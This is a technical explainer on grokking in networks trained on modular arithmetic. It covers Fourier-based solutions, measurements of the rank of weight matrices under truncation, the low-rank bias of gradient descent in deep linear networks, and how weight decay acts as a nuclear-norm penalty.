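This equals 1 for the correct answer and is less than 1 for every other answer. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) restates the algorithm, attributing the products to the attention and MLP layers and the final combination to the output and unembedding matrices.

A single frequency already puts the correct answer first, but only just. With $k=1$, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours on the circle score 0.998. If the network adds a second wave with $k=30$, the correct answer scores 2 and the best wrong answer, three places away, scores 1.88. Each frequency has its own near misses, and with several frequencies the waves all peak together only at the correct answer. A network therefore has a reason to use more than one, but it does not need all 48 that exist for a modulus of 97. (Frequencies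 $k$ and $97-k$ describe the same wave.)

An MLP has no attention with which to form products, but it can get them by squaring a sum. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, wrote down explicit weights for a network of this kind, in which each hidden unit adds one wave in $a$ to one wave in $b$. With $A=\omega a+\varphi_1$ and $B=\omega b+\varphi_2$, the square of that sum is

$$(\cos A+\cos B)^2=1+\tfrac12\cos 2A+\tfrac12\cos 2B+\cos(A+B)+\cos(A-B).$$

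Only the term $\cos(A+B)$ depends on $a+b$. The output weights for that unit are another wave, $\cos(\omega c+\varphi_3)$, and Gromov chose the phases so that $\varphi_1+\varphi_2=\varphi_3$. The useful terms from all the hidden units then have the same phase and add together, while the unwanted ones keep random phases and largely cancel. They cancel better with more units, so these hand-written weights are more accurate in wider networks. Gromov also trained such networks, with plain gradient descent and with AdamW, and found periodic weights whose phases roughly satisfied the same condition. The networks also succeeded at modular multiplication, but he had no formula for the weights in that case.

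### Two directions per frequency

If an embedding contains a single frequency, its row for the number $n$ is $\cos(\omega n)\,u+\sin(\omega n)\,v$, where $u$ and $v$ are fixed vectors. Stacking the 97 rows gives

$$W_E=\mathbf{c}\,u^{\top}+\mathbf{s}\,v^{\top},$$

where the column $\mathbf{c}$ lists the cosines and $\mathbf{s}$ the sines. This matrix has rank two. The cosine and sine columns of different frequencies are all perpendicular to each other, so $m$ frequencies need $2m$ directions as long as their vectors $u$ and $v$ are independent. All 48 frequencies together with a constant would fill the whole space, since $2\times48+1=97$. With four frequencies of equal strength and perpendicular vectors, the embedding would have eight equal singular values and an effective rank of exactly 8.

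Mehendale and Chopra tested this count in an October 2026 preprint. They trained their transformer from 15 random starts for 25,000 steps, and 14 of the runs grokked. All 15 runs they added later also grokked. For comparison, they used seven transformers that memorized without generalizing. One was the failed run from the first batch, and the other six had weaker weight decay, with three runs at each of two settings. They also trained 15 MLPs with squared error on modular addition for 100,000 steps, 15 more on each of two further tasks, and five on randomly shuffled labels.

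The number of directions was measured by replacing one trained matrix with its truncation to the top $k$ singular directions, leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and testing accuracy. The accuracy count is the smallest $k$ that kept 99% of the original test accuracy. The table shows the average accuracy count over the 14 transformers from the first batch that grokked, next to the number of directions that carry 99% of the sum of squared singular values.

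| Matrix | Maximum rank | Directions for 99% of squared size | Accuracy count |
|---|---|---|---|
| $W_E$ (embedding) | 97 | 30.4 | 7.7 |
| $W_Q$ / $W_K$ | 32 | 4.0 / 4.0 | 2.6 / 2.4 |
| $W_V$ | 32 | 24.3 | 10.9 |
| $W_O$ | 128 | 21.3 | 12.8 |
| $W_{\rm in}$ | 128 | 18.1 | 13.0 |
| $W_{\rm out}$ | 128 | 11.8 | 8.7 |
| $W_U$ (unembedding) | 98 | 23.8 | 8.8 |

On average, 4.2 frequencies held 90% of the embedding's strength. With two directions per frequency, a cosine and a sine, the expected total is about eight. The embedding, $W_{\rm out}$ and the unembedding come close to that, but $W_O$ and $W_{\rm in}$ need about 13. Attention may already form some of the products before the MLP block, in which case $W_{\rm in}$ would have to pass on more than the plain cosines and sines, but the counts alone can't confirm this.

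The very low counts for $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are unrelated to the Fourier solution. The network gives its answer at the position of the equals sign, so each attention head uses only one query vector. The gradients of each head's query and key matrices therefore have rank one, and the four heads together give rank four. Mehendale and Chopra found that $W_Q$ also had rank four in every transformer that failed to grok.

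The embedding uses 7.7 or 30.4 directions, depending on the criterion. About 22 of its directions together make up a few percent of its squared size, and removing them causes at most a few wrong answers. But the leading directions are essential. Truncating $W_{\rm in}$ to its top 13 or so directions kept accuracy at 99.8%, while projecting it onto the same number of random directions reduced accuracy to 12.5%, and keeping only its weakest directions reduced it to 5.5%. For the embedding, both controls reduced accuracy to chance.

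### When accuracy hides what the outputs use

Accuracy depends only on which output is largest. The margin is the gap between the output for the correct answer and the largest output for a wrong one. When the margin is wide, the outputs can change considerably without changing any answers, so the number of directions needed to preserve accuracy can fall simply because margins have grown.

Suppose a matrix has one strong and one weak direction, and only the strong one changes during training. The weak direction always adds 0.1 to the correct output and subtracts 0.1 from the highest-scoring wrong output.

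| | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Strong direction alone (correct, wrong) | 0.20, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.20 |
| Both directions (correct, wrong) | 0.30, 0.20 | 0.70, 0.10 |
| Margin with both | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Answer without the weak direction | wrong | correct |
| Change in outputs without the weak direction | 39% | 20% |

If every test example behaves like this, the accuracy count falls from 2 to 1, even though deleting the weak direction still changes the outputs by a fifth of their size.

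Mehendale and Chopra therefore also used an output count, the smallest $k$ for which the outputs $f_{[k]}$ of the truncated network stay within 10% of the originals over all test inputs:

$$\|f_{[k]}-f\|\le 0.1\,\|f\|.$$

For networks trained with cross-entropy, they first subtracted each input's average score, because adding the same amount to every score does not affect the loss. Choosing a tolerance stricter than 10% gives higher counts. In one of their MLPs trained with cross-entropy, for example, the final count was 81 at 10% and 100 at 5%.

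In the finished transformers, the output counts of $W_E$, $W_{\rm in}$, $W_{\rm out}$ and $W_U$ were 8–13, close to the accuracy counts. Wide margins therefore do not explain the low numbers in the transformer. The MLP trained with squared error behaved very differently:

| Training step | Test accuracy | Median margin | Accuracy count | Output count | Effective rank of $W_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
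| 11,000 | 67% | 0.025 | 119 | 122 | 115.8 |
| 20,000 | 100% | 0.470 | 65 | 122 | 114.4 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 0.611 | 89 | 127 | 104.0 |

The accuracy count was 110 of 128 at step 12,500, around the grokking onset, and then fell to 65. It fell because the margin more than quadrupled over the same period, not because the network compressed its solution to half the available directions. The output count stayed at 122. An untrained MLP has an output count of 116 and one trained on shuffled labels has 123, so on this measure the generalizing network is no more compact than a memorizing one.

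After step 20,000 the accuracy count climbed back to 89 even though the effective rank was falling. The MLP squares its hidden values, so removing a weak part $h_{\rm rest}$ from the total $h_{\rm top}+h_{\rm rest}$ changes the result by

$$(h_{\rm top}+h_{\rm rest})^2-h_{\rm top}^2=2h_{\rm top}h_{\rm rest}+h_{\rm rest}^2.$$

The leading directions grew late in training, which lowered the effective rank but also enlarged the cross term $2h_{\rm top}h_{\rm rest}$. This term nearly doubled between steps 20,000 and 100,000, while the margin rose by only 30%. As a result, this network relied more on its small singular values even as its effective rank fell. Keeping only the top 65 directions gave 99% accuracy at step 20,000 but 58% at the end.

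Mehendale and Chopra also added random noise to the hidden values of the finished MLP. Noise confined to the directions that the accuracy count leaves out reduced accuracy to 71%, compared with 92% for the same amount of noise in the directions it includes. The "unused" directions are therefore connected to the outputs, even though the network can pick the right answer without their usual contents.

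### Cleanup in the transformer

Nanda and colleagues divide training into memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. The rotation algorithm develops during circuit formation, while the memorized answers are still in place. During cleanup, the network loses the components that serve only memorization. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which builds on this work, explains that test accuracy jumps only during cleanup because, until then, noise from the memorized answers badly degrades the general algorithm's output.

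The output counts fell during this last phase. Three thousand steps before the onset, when test accuracy was about 16%, Mehendale and Chopra's transformers needed between 27 and 53 directions, depending on the matrix. At the onset they needed 11–17, and 3,000 steps later they needed 9–14. For $W_{\rm in}$ alone, the averages at these three points were 28, 16 and 14. Mehendale and Chopra call this narrowing subspace crystallization.

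Two measures from Nanda and colleagues, both computed on the training cells, allow the timing of this narrowing to be compared with cleanup. The restricted loss keeps only the parts of the outputs that vary at the embedding's five strongest frequencies, so it falls once the rotation algorithm works. The excluded loss removes those parts. It stays low while the remainder can still reproduce memorized answers and rises as that ability disappears. On average, the restricted loss was halfway down about 1,970 steps before the onset, and the excluded loss was halfway up about 1,030 steps before it. The output counts of $W_{\rm in}$, $W_{\rm out}$ and $W_U$ reached their halfway points 740–960 steps before the onset, well before the steepest fall in the effective rank of $W_{\rm in}$. The embedding narrowed later, around the onset.

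The timing fits the idea that losing the memorized answers frees directions, though the excluded loss measures memorization imperfectly. Guessing evenly among 97 answers gives a loss of 4.6, and the excluded loss was already 4.8 at the start of the window. It climbed above 16, so by then the leftover outputs favoured wrong answers. The transformers that never grokked are better evidence that the narrowing is tied to generalization. The one with the same weight decay as the grokked runs ended with output counts of 23 for the embedding, 26 for $W_{\rm in}$, 49 for $W_{\rm out}$ and 55 for the unembedding, compared with 9, 14, 9 and 9 in the networks that grokked.

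### Why the MLP needs almost every direction

The transformer uses one embedding for both numbers, so each frequency uses two directions there. The first layer of the MLP has separate columns for $a$ and $b$. A unit that responds to $\cos(\omega a+\varphi_1)+\cos(\omega b+\varphi_2)$ combines four basic patterns, $\cos\omega a$, $\sin\omega a$, $\cos\omega b$ and $\sin\omega b$, in proportions set by its two phases. Other units with the same frequency have different phases, so together the units can use all four directions.

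The MLP also uses many more frequencies. In Mehendale and Chopra's runs, 45 of the 48 frequencies held 99% of the strength of $W_1$. At four directions each, they would require 180 directions, but $W_1$ has only 128. The solution is as orderly as the transformer's, with each unit close to a single wave, but it can hardly be low-rank.

Mehendale and Chopra rejected the rule that the accuracy count is twice the number of frequencies, because it failed for addition modulo 113, where it gave 105.5 and the measured count was 85.5. The rule was close here, where 45 frequencies gave 90 and the final count was 89, and for multiplication modulo 97, where it gave 90.0 and the measured count was 89.8.

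The squared-error loss gives the MLP a reason to keep so many frequencies. Its target is a single spike at the correct answer, and a spike contains all 97 Fourier components in equal amounts. One frequency accounts for two of them, its cosine and its sine. If a network reproduces the target exactly and then loses one frequency, its outputs change by

$$\sqrt{2/97}\approx 14\%,$$

which is more than the output count tolerates. Cross-entropy does not ask for a spike, and a few frequencies are enough to put the correct answer well ahead.

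The loss explains only part of the difference. When Mehendale and Chopra trained the MLP with cross-entropy, its output count was still about 120 just after the onset, then drifted down to 81 or 70 by the end of training, depending on the learning rate. Weight decay does not explain the rest. When they raised it until the weights shrank by the same fraction per step as in the transformer, the final output count rose from 70 to 118. None of their MLPs narrowed during the transition, so they attribute the gap to the architecture. Training a transformer with squared error would test this further. If the transformer fitted the targets closely, it should need nearly every frequency, so its embedding should stay close to full rank.

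Two MLPs that start from different random weights also end up with different directions. Their strongest frequencies hardly overlap, and the leading subspaces of their first layers overlap no more than random subspaces do. Even so, Mehendale and Chopra got 96% accuracy when they fed one network's hidden values into another's output layer after applying a rotation fitted on training inputs. Without the rotation, accuracy was 1%. The number of directions can therefore be stable across runs even when the directions differ.

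### Solutions that break under truncation

Some results seem to contradict the low counts in the transformer. Xu (2026), in *The Geometry of Multi-Task Grokking*, trained two-layer transformers to do addition and multiplication modulo 97 at the same time. After the models had grokked, Xu took the change in each matrix since the start of training, $\Delta W=W_{\rm final}-W_{\rm init}$, and kept only the directions with the largest singular values. Accuracy was at chance with 64 of the 128 directions and above 99% on both tasks with all 128. Setting the smaller half of the individual weight changes to zero also reduced accuracy to chance, although the larger half carried 99.3% of the total squared change. Xu named this holographic incompressibility, meaning that the solution is spread across all the matrices at full rank.

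*Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank* (Xu, 2026) extended the test to three tasks, three network sizes and five weight decay strengths. This version of the test left the embedding and output layers as trained and truncated the changes in all the other matrices at once. Keeping 50 directions per matrix preserved about 88% of the squared change, but accuracy stayed at chance. With 64 directions, the smallest network scored 67% under the weakest decay and 3.5% under the strongest.

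Xu recovered 93–99% of the original accuracy using five directions taken from the training trajectory. These directions are not comparable with singular directions, because a single trajectory direction can have full rank in every matrix. They also do not reduce storage, since five directions for the smallest network contain about 1.6 million numbers, while the network itself has 315,427 weights.

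The conflict with Mehendale and Chopra largely comes down to what the two truncated. They truncated the final weights, and Xu truncated the change since initialization. In the two-task runs with a weight decay of 1.0, grokking took about 13,000 steps, by which point decay alone had shrunk the initial weights to about two millionths of their size. The final matrix therefore contains practically nothing of $W_{\rm init}$, and $\Delta W$ contains a nearly complete copy of $-W_{\rm init}$, which is a random matrix of full rank. Adding the truncated change back to the initial weights gives

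$$W_{\rm init}+[\,W_{\rm final}-W_{\rm init}\,]_{k}.$$

The two copies of $W_{\rm init}$ cancel only if all the directions are kept. Otherwise, part of this random matrix remains as noise, which could ruin the network even if $W_{\rm final}$ itself had rank 8.

Xu's spectra also support this explanation. In the two smaller network sizes, about 51% of the directions accounted for 90% of the changes' squared size, and about 80% accounted for 99%. For a large square matrix of random numbers, the theoretical figures are 51% and 77%. The effect of weight decay also fits, since stronger decay tends to leave smaller final weights, which the same leftover noise would obscure more easily. Xu instead interprets that effect as a sign that strong decay pushes essential information into the small singular values.

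The same problem affects a test in which Xu scaled the change by 5% in either direction and saw accuracy collapse. Scaling it down gives

$$W_{\rm init}+0.95\,(W_{\rm final}-W_{\rm init})=0.95\,W_{\rm final}+0.05\,W_{\rm init},$$

so the test also mixes 5% of the original random weights back in, and the collapse need not mean that the solution is sensitive to its own scale.

The late decline of the truncated MLP shows that small singular directions can still matter. Xu's networks could also need more directions than Mehendale and Chopra's because they learn several tasks in shared matrices, and because the three-task experiments truncate every matrix at once, so the errors can add up. Truncating Xu's final matrices one at a time would show how much of the incompressibility remains when the initial weights are excluded.

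## The low-rank bias of gradient descent without weight decay

When Yunis and colleagues trained on 90% of the addition table, the weights moved toward low rank with no weight decay, so gradient descent must be able to concentrate a spectrum without a penalty on the weights. Theorists understand this best in deep linear networks, whose $N$ layers together act as one matrix:

$$W=W_N W_{N-1}\cdots W_1.$$

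If the hidden layers are wide enough, $W$ can be any matrix of any rank, just as with a single layer. But training the factors instead of $W$ itself changes which solution gradient descent finds.

The usual test is matrix completion, in which the network has to fill in the many hidden entries of a low-rank matrix from the visible ones, much as a grokking network fills in an addition table. Infinitely many matrices fit the visible entries. If gradient descent trains $W$ directly, a hidden entry has no effect on the loss and never moves from its starting value. With two or more layers and small initial weights, gradient descent can recover the matrix without any penalty, as *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) points out. Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, completed 100 × 100 matrices of rank 5 and rank 10 this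 way. When few entries were visible, networks with three or four layers were much more accurate than networks with two.

### Why large singular values grow faster

Arora and colleagues derived how the singular values of the product change during training. Their result is for gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps:

$$\frac{d\sigma_r}{dt}=N\,\sigma_r^{\,2-2/N}\,g_r,\qquad g_r=-\,u_r^{\top}\,\nabla\ell(W)\,v_r.$$

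Here $g_r$ is how fast the loss falls as the singular value $\sigma_r$ increases. With one layer, $\sigma_r$ grows at the rate $g_r$. With more layers, its growth rate also depends on its current size.

The exponent comes from applying the chain rule twice. If the layers are balanced, as defined earlier, each one stretches direction $r$ by the same factor $s=\sigma_r^{1/N}$. A small change in one layer's factor changes the product by $s^{N-1}$ times as much, so gradient descent changes that factor at the rate $s^{N-1}g_r$. This in turn changes the product at $s^{N-1}$ times that rate, or $s^{2N-2}g_r$. Summing over the $N$ layers gives $N s^{2N-2}g_r = N\sigma_r^{2-2/N}g_r$.

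Small random initial weights are close to balanced, meaning that $W_{j+1}^{\top}W_{j+1}-W_jW_j^{\top}$ is close to zero for each pair of adjacent layers. Cohen and Razin (2024) prove in *Lecture Notes on Linear Neural Networks* that gradient flow never changes this difference. If each of two layers is a single number, $w_1$ changes at the rate $w_2g$ and $w_2$ at the rate $w_1g$, where $g$ is the negative derivative of the loss with respect to the product $w_2w_1$, so their squares change at the same rate. If the weights start at 0.01 and 0.03, their squares always differ by 0.0008, which is negligible once both weights have grown to about 1. Starting at 1 and 3 instead keeps the squares 8 apart throughout training.

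The effect of depth can be illustrated with two singular values that start at 0.02 and 0.01 and are subject to the same pull. Training stops when the larger one reaches 1.

| Layers | Growth rate | Larger value | Smaller value | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | | 0.02 | 0.01 | 1.89 |
| $N=1$ | $g$ | 1 | 0.99 | 2.00 |
| $N=2$ | $2\sigma g$ | 1 | 0.50 | 1.89 |
| $N=3$ | $3\sigma^{4/3}g$ | 1 | 0.13 | 1.44 |

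With one layer, both values gain 0.98 and end up almost equal. With two layers, both grow exponentially by a factor of 50. With three layers, the equation implies that $\sigma^{-1/3}$ falls by the same amount for both. It falls by 2.68 for the larger value, from 3.68 to 1, so it falls from 4.64 to 1.96 for the smaller one, which therefore ends at $1/1.96^3 \approx 0.13$.

The gap between the two values grows in both deeper networks, but with two layers their ratio stays at 2, so the effective rank does not fall. A two-layer network lowers the effective rank only if the pulls on the two values differ. For example, suppose both values start at 0.01 and one receives half as much pull as the other. When the value with the stronger pull has grown a hundredfold to 1, the other has grown tenfold to 0.1. In a single-layer network, the other would have reached 0.505.

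Small initial weights strengthen this effect because the values have further to grow. If both start at 0.0001, the stronger one grows 10,000-fold to reach 1, while the weaker one grows only 100-fold, to 0.01. With three layers, small initial weights widen the gap even when the pulls are equal. If the values start at 0.0002 and 0.0001, the smaller one is only 0.006 when the larger one reaches 1. If they start at 0.5 and 0.25, the smaller one is 0.43 at that point, so their ratio has hardly changed.

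The pull also fades as the network fits its data. If a few strong directions are enough to fit the visible entries, the gradient vanishes and the weak directions stay small. Arora and colleagues saw this pattern when they completed a rank-5 matrix from 2,000 visible entries and a table of film ratings from 10,000. Each leading singular value stayed near zero for a while and then rose quickly, so the rank built up direction by direction. The rise was sharper in deeper networks.

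### Rank or norm

Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured that gradient descent on two factors, with small steps and small initial weights, finds the solution with the smallest nuclear norm. A bias toward small nuclear norm is hard to distinguish from a bias toward low rank when many entries are visible, because the two properties often occur together. Arora and colleagues compared the two explanations on tasks with too few visible entries for minimizing the nuclear norm to recover the matrix. On these tasks, gradient descent found solutions with a lower effective rank and a higher nuclear norm than the minimum-nuclear-norm solution, especially with three layers.

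Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, constructed a case where the two goals conflict completely. Three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix are visible and the fourth, $x$, is hidden:

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}x&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The determinant is −1 for every $x$, so the two singular values always multiply to 1. At $x=0$ both are 1, the nuclear norm has its minimum of 2, and the effective rank is 2. At $x=10$ the singular values are about 10.1 and 0.1, the nuclear norm is 10.2, and the effective rank is 1.06. Lowering the effective rank toward 1 requires $x$ to grow without limit, which makes the nuclear norm grow without limit too.

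In half of all random starts, $x$ grows. The growth rate $N\sigma^{2-2/N}g$ vanishes at $\sigma=0$ when there are two or more layers, so no singular value can cross zero, and the determinant of the product keeps its initial sign. If that sign is positive, then

$$W_{11}W_{22}>W_{12}W_{21}$$

throughout training. As the network fits the visible entries, the right side approaches 1 and $W_{22}$ approaches 0, which forces $W_{11}$ toward infinity. Every matrix norm then grows without bound while the effective rank approaches 1.

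This rules out norm minimization as a general description of gradient descent. It is weaker evidence that gradient descent minimizes rank, because in this example the fixed sign of the determinant forces the rank down. The theorem also doesn't cover the half of initializations that have a negative determinant. Razin and Cohen suggest that rank minimization may be a more useful interpretation, and the experiments on larger matrices support it.

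### Beyond linear networks

Razin (2024), in *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank*, extends the low-rank bias to some nonlinear networks by replacing matrices with tensors, which are arrays with more than two axes. The rank of a tensor is the smallest number of simple products that add up to it, where each product combines one vector per axis. The squared units in Mehendale and Chopra's MLP have a similar form. If unit $r$ has input weights $p_r(a)$ and $q_r(b)$ and output weights $z_r(c)$, the part of the score that combines the two numbers is proportional to

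$$\sum_r z_r(c)\,p_r(a)\,q_r(b),$$

with one simple product per hidden unit. A bias toward low tensor rank would therefore favour solutions that use few hidden units, which would also limit the rank of $W_1$. The MLP actually uses nearly all of its directions. This does not contradict the theory, which concerns small initial weights, but it does mean that the bias has little visible effect in this network.

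ReLU networks may not minimize rank even from a small initialization. In *Implicit Regularization Towards Rank Minimization in ReLU Networks*, Timor, Vardi and Shamir (2022) studied a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLU units and two outputs, trained on two examples with squared error. The targets point in different directions, and the angle between the input vectors is between 90° and 180°, exclusive. A linear network would need rank 2 to fit these examples, but a ReLU network can fit them with a first layer of rank 1, in which the two hidden units have exactly opposite weight vectors and each responds to only one example.

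Timor and colleagues prove that gradient flow from small weights never finds that solution. If gradient flow fits the examples exactly, the first layer has rank 2. A hidden unit that responds to only one input has a gradient only along that input, so its weights grow in that direction. Since the two inputs are not opposite, the two weight vectors do not become opposite either. They ran the experiment 288 times, and the stable rank stayed well above 1 in all 79 runs that fitted the data. However, they chose inputs about 90.6° apart. If each weight vector lined up with its input, that angle would make the two singular values almost equal, whereas inputs close to 180° apart could give a matrix close to rank 1.

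They also have positive results for very deep ReLU networks with one output. Suppose that a network with $k$ layers fits the data and that the squared weights in each layer add up to at most $B^2$. Among networks with $k'>k$ layers that fit the data, take the one with the smallest overall norm. For each layer, divide the largest singular value by the square root of the sum of all the squared singular values. This ratio is one over the square root of the stable rank, and its average over the layers is at least

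$$B^{-k/k'}.$$

With $k=2$, $B=10$ and 20 layers, the bound is 0.79, which corresponds to a stable rank of about 1.6. With three layers it is 0.22, which allows a stable rank of about 22.

Every layer has to pass the signal on, so the layers' largest singular values must be at least about 1 on average. Otherwise, the output would shrink to almost nothing. In the deep minimum-norm network, each layer's total norm is also close to 1, so its other singular values must be close to 0.

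This theorem assumes that training minimizes the norm, but gradient flow on squared error is not known to do so without a penalty. For binary classification with a logistic loss, Timor and colleagues can drop the penalty because earlier work showed that gradient flow favours large margins relative to the weight norm. Their upper bound on the stable rank approaches about 2 as depth grows. But their proof assumes that training finds the solution with the largest such margin, while the earlier work guarantees only a stationary point, where no small change gives a first-order improvement. The bound also becomes useful only at 20 layers, so it barely constrains the rank of most grokking networks, which have one hidden layer or one transformer block.

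The growth law from the linear theory does not apply as derived to practical networks, whose layers Yunis and colleagues found to be only weakly aligned. The larger singular values in these networks still grew disproportionately fast. In an MLP trained to classify small photographs, Yunis and colleagues found that the inner layers became aligned and stayed aligned even without weight decay. With random labels, the alignment appeared and then disappeared. Some alignment can therefore develop across a nonlinear layer, but whether it lasts depends on the data.

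### What carries over to grokking

The linear theory assumes that weights start tiny and that training adds directions as they are needed to fit the data. Grokking networks start with random weights of full rank, fit the training data while the rank is still high, and lose rank late. In Mehendale and Chopra's MLP, the starting entries of $W_1$ have a typical size of 1, compared with 0.001 for the weights in the experiments of Arora and colleagues, although the two networks also scale their outputs differently. The theory explains low rank by saying that unused directions never grow, and this explanation cannot apply to directions that start large.

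Faster growth of the leading directions could still lower the effective rank, and something like this happens in the MLP. Mehendale and Chopra found that the network groks without weight decay, with an onset (95% test accuracy) near step 12,700. Raising the decay to 0.1 delayed the onset only to about step 13,400. The late fall in effective rank was 15% without decay, 10% at their usual setting of 0.01, and 0.5% at 0.1. In this network, the gradient lowers the effective rank and weight decay limits the drop.

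Three runs continued from step 20,000 to step 100,000 without decay. The largest singular value of $W_1$ grew from 111 to 261, and the effective rank fell from 115 to 98. The weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) rose from 726 to 1,257, so rank and norm moved in opposite directions, as in the example of Razin and Cohen. The growth law may not fully explain the fall in rank. In the runs with the usual decay, the share of the gradient's squared norm in the 65 leading directions rose from 43% to 87%. A larger gradient in those directions would make them grow faster even if their growth did not depend on their size.

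The late fall in effective rank also depends on the step size. By then, the MLP's gradients are so small that the constant $\epsilon=10^{-8}$ dominates the denominator in AdamW's update. The updates then amount to gradient descent with momentum and a learning rate of $0.001/10^{-8}$, or 100,000. Mehendale and Chopra continued the runs with ordinary gradient descent at that rate, keeping the usual amount of decay per step, and the effective rank fell to 108. At a rate of 1,000, it rose to 118 because the leading directions grew too slowly to outpace the decay.

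The MLP had 100% test accuracy by step 20,000, so this late growth cannot explain how it learned to generalize. The bias could act earlier, while a generalizing solution is still small and competing with the memorized answers. Yunis and colleagues saw aligned directions in their transformer start in the middle of the ranking and move to the top. In the linear theory, a singular value $\sigma$ grows by the fraction $N\sigma^{1-2/N}g$ of its own size per unit of time, where $N$ is the number of layers and $g$ is the pull on that direction. With two layers this fraction does not depend on size, so a small direction overtakes a large one whenever its pull is stronger for long enough. With three layers, a direction one eighth as large needs twice the pull to grow at the same relative rate. Depth therefore makes overtaking harder, and nobody has measured these pulls in a grokking transformer.

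In a linear network, the gradient disappears once the training loss reaches zero, so gradient descent alone does not remove any unneeded singular values that remain. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) reports an experiment in which two factors were trained with a small amount of weight decay to complete a 20 × 20 matrix of rank 3. The training loss soon fell to zero while the test loss stayed high. Later, all but three singular values began to shrink, and the product eventually matched the hidden matrix. Weight decay has this effect because a penalty on the squared entries of two factors acts as a nuclear-norm penalty on their product, as *An Overview of Low-Rank Structures* (2025) explains.

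## What weight decay does to rank

Since uniform shrinking leaves the effective rank unchanged, weight decay lowers it only where gradients fail to rebuild what decay removes.

The matrix in the earlier example has two singular values of 4 and six of 0.5. Suppose the gradients add 0.004 per step to each of the large values, which exactly offsets the decay, and add nothing to the small ones.

| Step | Two large values | Six small values | Effective rank | Squared variant |
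|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 4.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.18 | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 4,000 | 4 | 0.009 | 2.1 | 2.0 |

The effective rank falls by more than half, even though the two maintained directions never change. The squared variant of effective rank completes most of its fall by step 1,000, so the same compression would appear to happen at different times depending on which measure is used.

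In real training, the gradient along a direction is seldom exactly zero. If it adds a constant amount $c$ per step to a singular value, the value settles where decay removes the same amount, at $\sigma=1{,}000\,c$. A singular value that receives 0.0001 per step therefore settles at 0.1, which is small but not zero.

Mehendale and Chopra's one-layer transformers went through this process well before they grokked. As the random initial weights decayed, the effective rank of $W_{\rm in}$ fell to a plateau at about 60% of its starting value, whether or not the network later generalized. At step 5,000, before any run had generalized, 99% of the matrix's squared Frobenius norm lay in about 74 directions in the runs that later grokked and 75 in the one run with the same weight decay that never did. Weaker decay left more directions at that step, with 92 at a weight decay of 0.3 and 113 at 0.1.

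The key matrix $W_K$ shows this even more clearly, because gradients reach only one direction per attention head. After 25,000 steps, a weight decay of 0.3 shrinks the initial weights to 0.06% of their original size, and in Mehendale and Chopra's runs at that setting, $W_K$ had 4 directions left by the same 99% criterion. A weight decay of 0.1 shrinks the initial weights to 8%, and $W_K$ still had 18 or 19 directions.

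### Why decay on two factors penalizes rank

Decay has a stronger effect when the network uses two matrices only through their product. Write $\|A\|^2$ for the sum of the squared entries of $A$, and $\|AB\|_*$ for the nuclear norm of the product. Then

$$\|A\|^2+\|B\|^2\;\ge\;2\,\|AB\|_*.$$

To prove this, let $\sigma_i$, $u_i$ and $v_i$ be the singular values and vectors of $AB$. Each singular value is a dot product:

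$$\sigma_i=u_i^{\top}ABv_i=(A^{\top}u_i)\cdot(Bv_i)\;\le\;\tfrac12\left(|A^{\top}u_i|^2+|Bv_i|^2\right).$$

The inequality holds because a dot product is at most the product of the two lengths, and $xy\le\frac12(x^2+y^2)$ for any two numbers. Since the $u_i$ are perpendicular unit vectors, summing $|A^{\top}u_i|^2$ over $i$ gives at most $\|A\|^2$, and the corresponding terms for $B$ add up to at most $\|B\|^2$. The two sides are equal when each factor has size $\sqrt{\sigma_i}$ along direction $i$. The smallest possible value of $\|A\|^2+\|B\|^2$ for a given product is therefore exactly twice the product's nuclear norm.

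A penalty on the nuclear norm favours low rank because it pulls equally hard on every singular value, and a weak one can reach zero. A squared penalty on a single matrix pulls in proportion to size, so the pull fades as the value shrinks. The growth law for deep linear networks shows the same difference. Adding the penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}$ times the squared weights to $N$ balanced layers gives

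$$\frac{d\sigma}{dt}=N\sigma^{2-2/N}g-N\lambda\sigma,$$

where $g$ is the pull of the data on that direction. With one layer the right side is $g-\lambda\sigma$, and any positive pull keeps the direction alive. With two layers it is $2\sigma(g-\lambda)$, so a direction whose pull stays below $\lambda$ fades to zero.

Kobayashi, Akram and von Oswald (2024), in *Weight decay induces low-rank attention layers*, fully solved the case of a linear network trained on uncorrelated inputs with equal variance. Without decay, the network would reproduce a target matrix with singular values $s_i$. With decay of strength $\lambda$, the singular values of a single matrix settle at $s_i/(1+\lambda)$. Those of a product of two matrices settle at $s_i-\lambda$, or at zero if $s_i \le \lambda$.

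| | | | | | | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 4.4 |
| Single matrix | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 4.4 |
| Product of two | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 2.7 |

Because the inputs have equal variance in every direction, no amount of decay changes the effective rank of the single matrix here. If the inputs hardly varied along some direction, decay would shrink the corresponding weights more, because the data would constrain them only weakly.

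Kobayashi and colleagues prove that the nuclear-norm penalty takes hold before the very end of training. Gradient flow alone would preserve the imbalance between two layers, but weight decay shrinks it like $e^{-2\lambda t}$. The weight-decay penalty therefore converges exponentially fast to the nuclear-norm penalty for any differentiable loss, provided the weights stay bounded. At the transformer's rate of decay, 14% of the initial imbalance would remain after 1,000 steps and 0.03% after 4,000. At the rate in Mehendale and Chopra's MLP, 78% would remain at the grokking onset. These figures are rough because the exact law doesn't hold under AdamW, which rescales each weight separately.

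Each attention head uses its query and key matrices only through the product $W_K^{\top}W_Q$, and its value and output matrices only through their product. Kobayashi and colleagues found that weight decay considerably reduced the rank of both products in vision and language models. This side effect sometimes made the language models perform worse, and setting the decay for attention separately had advantages.

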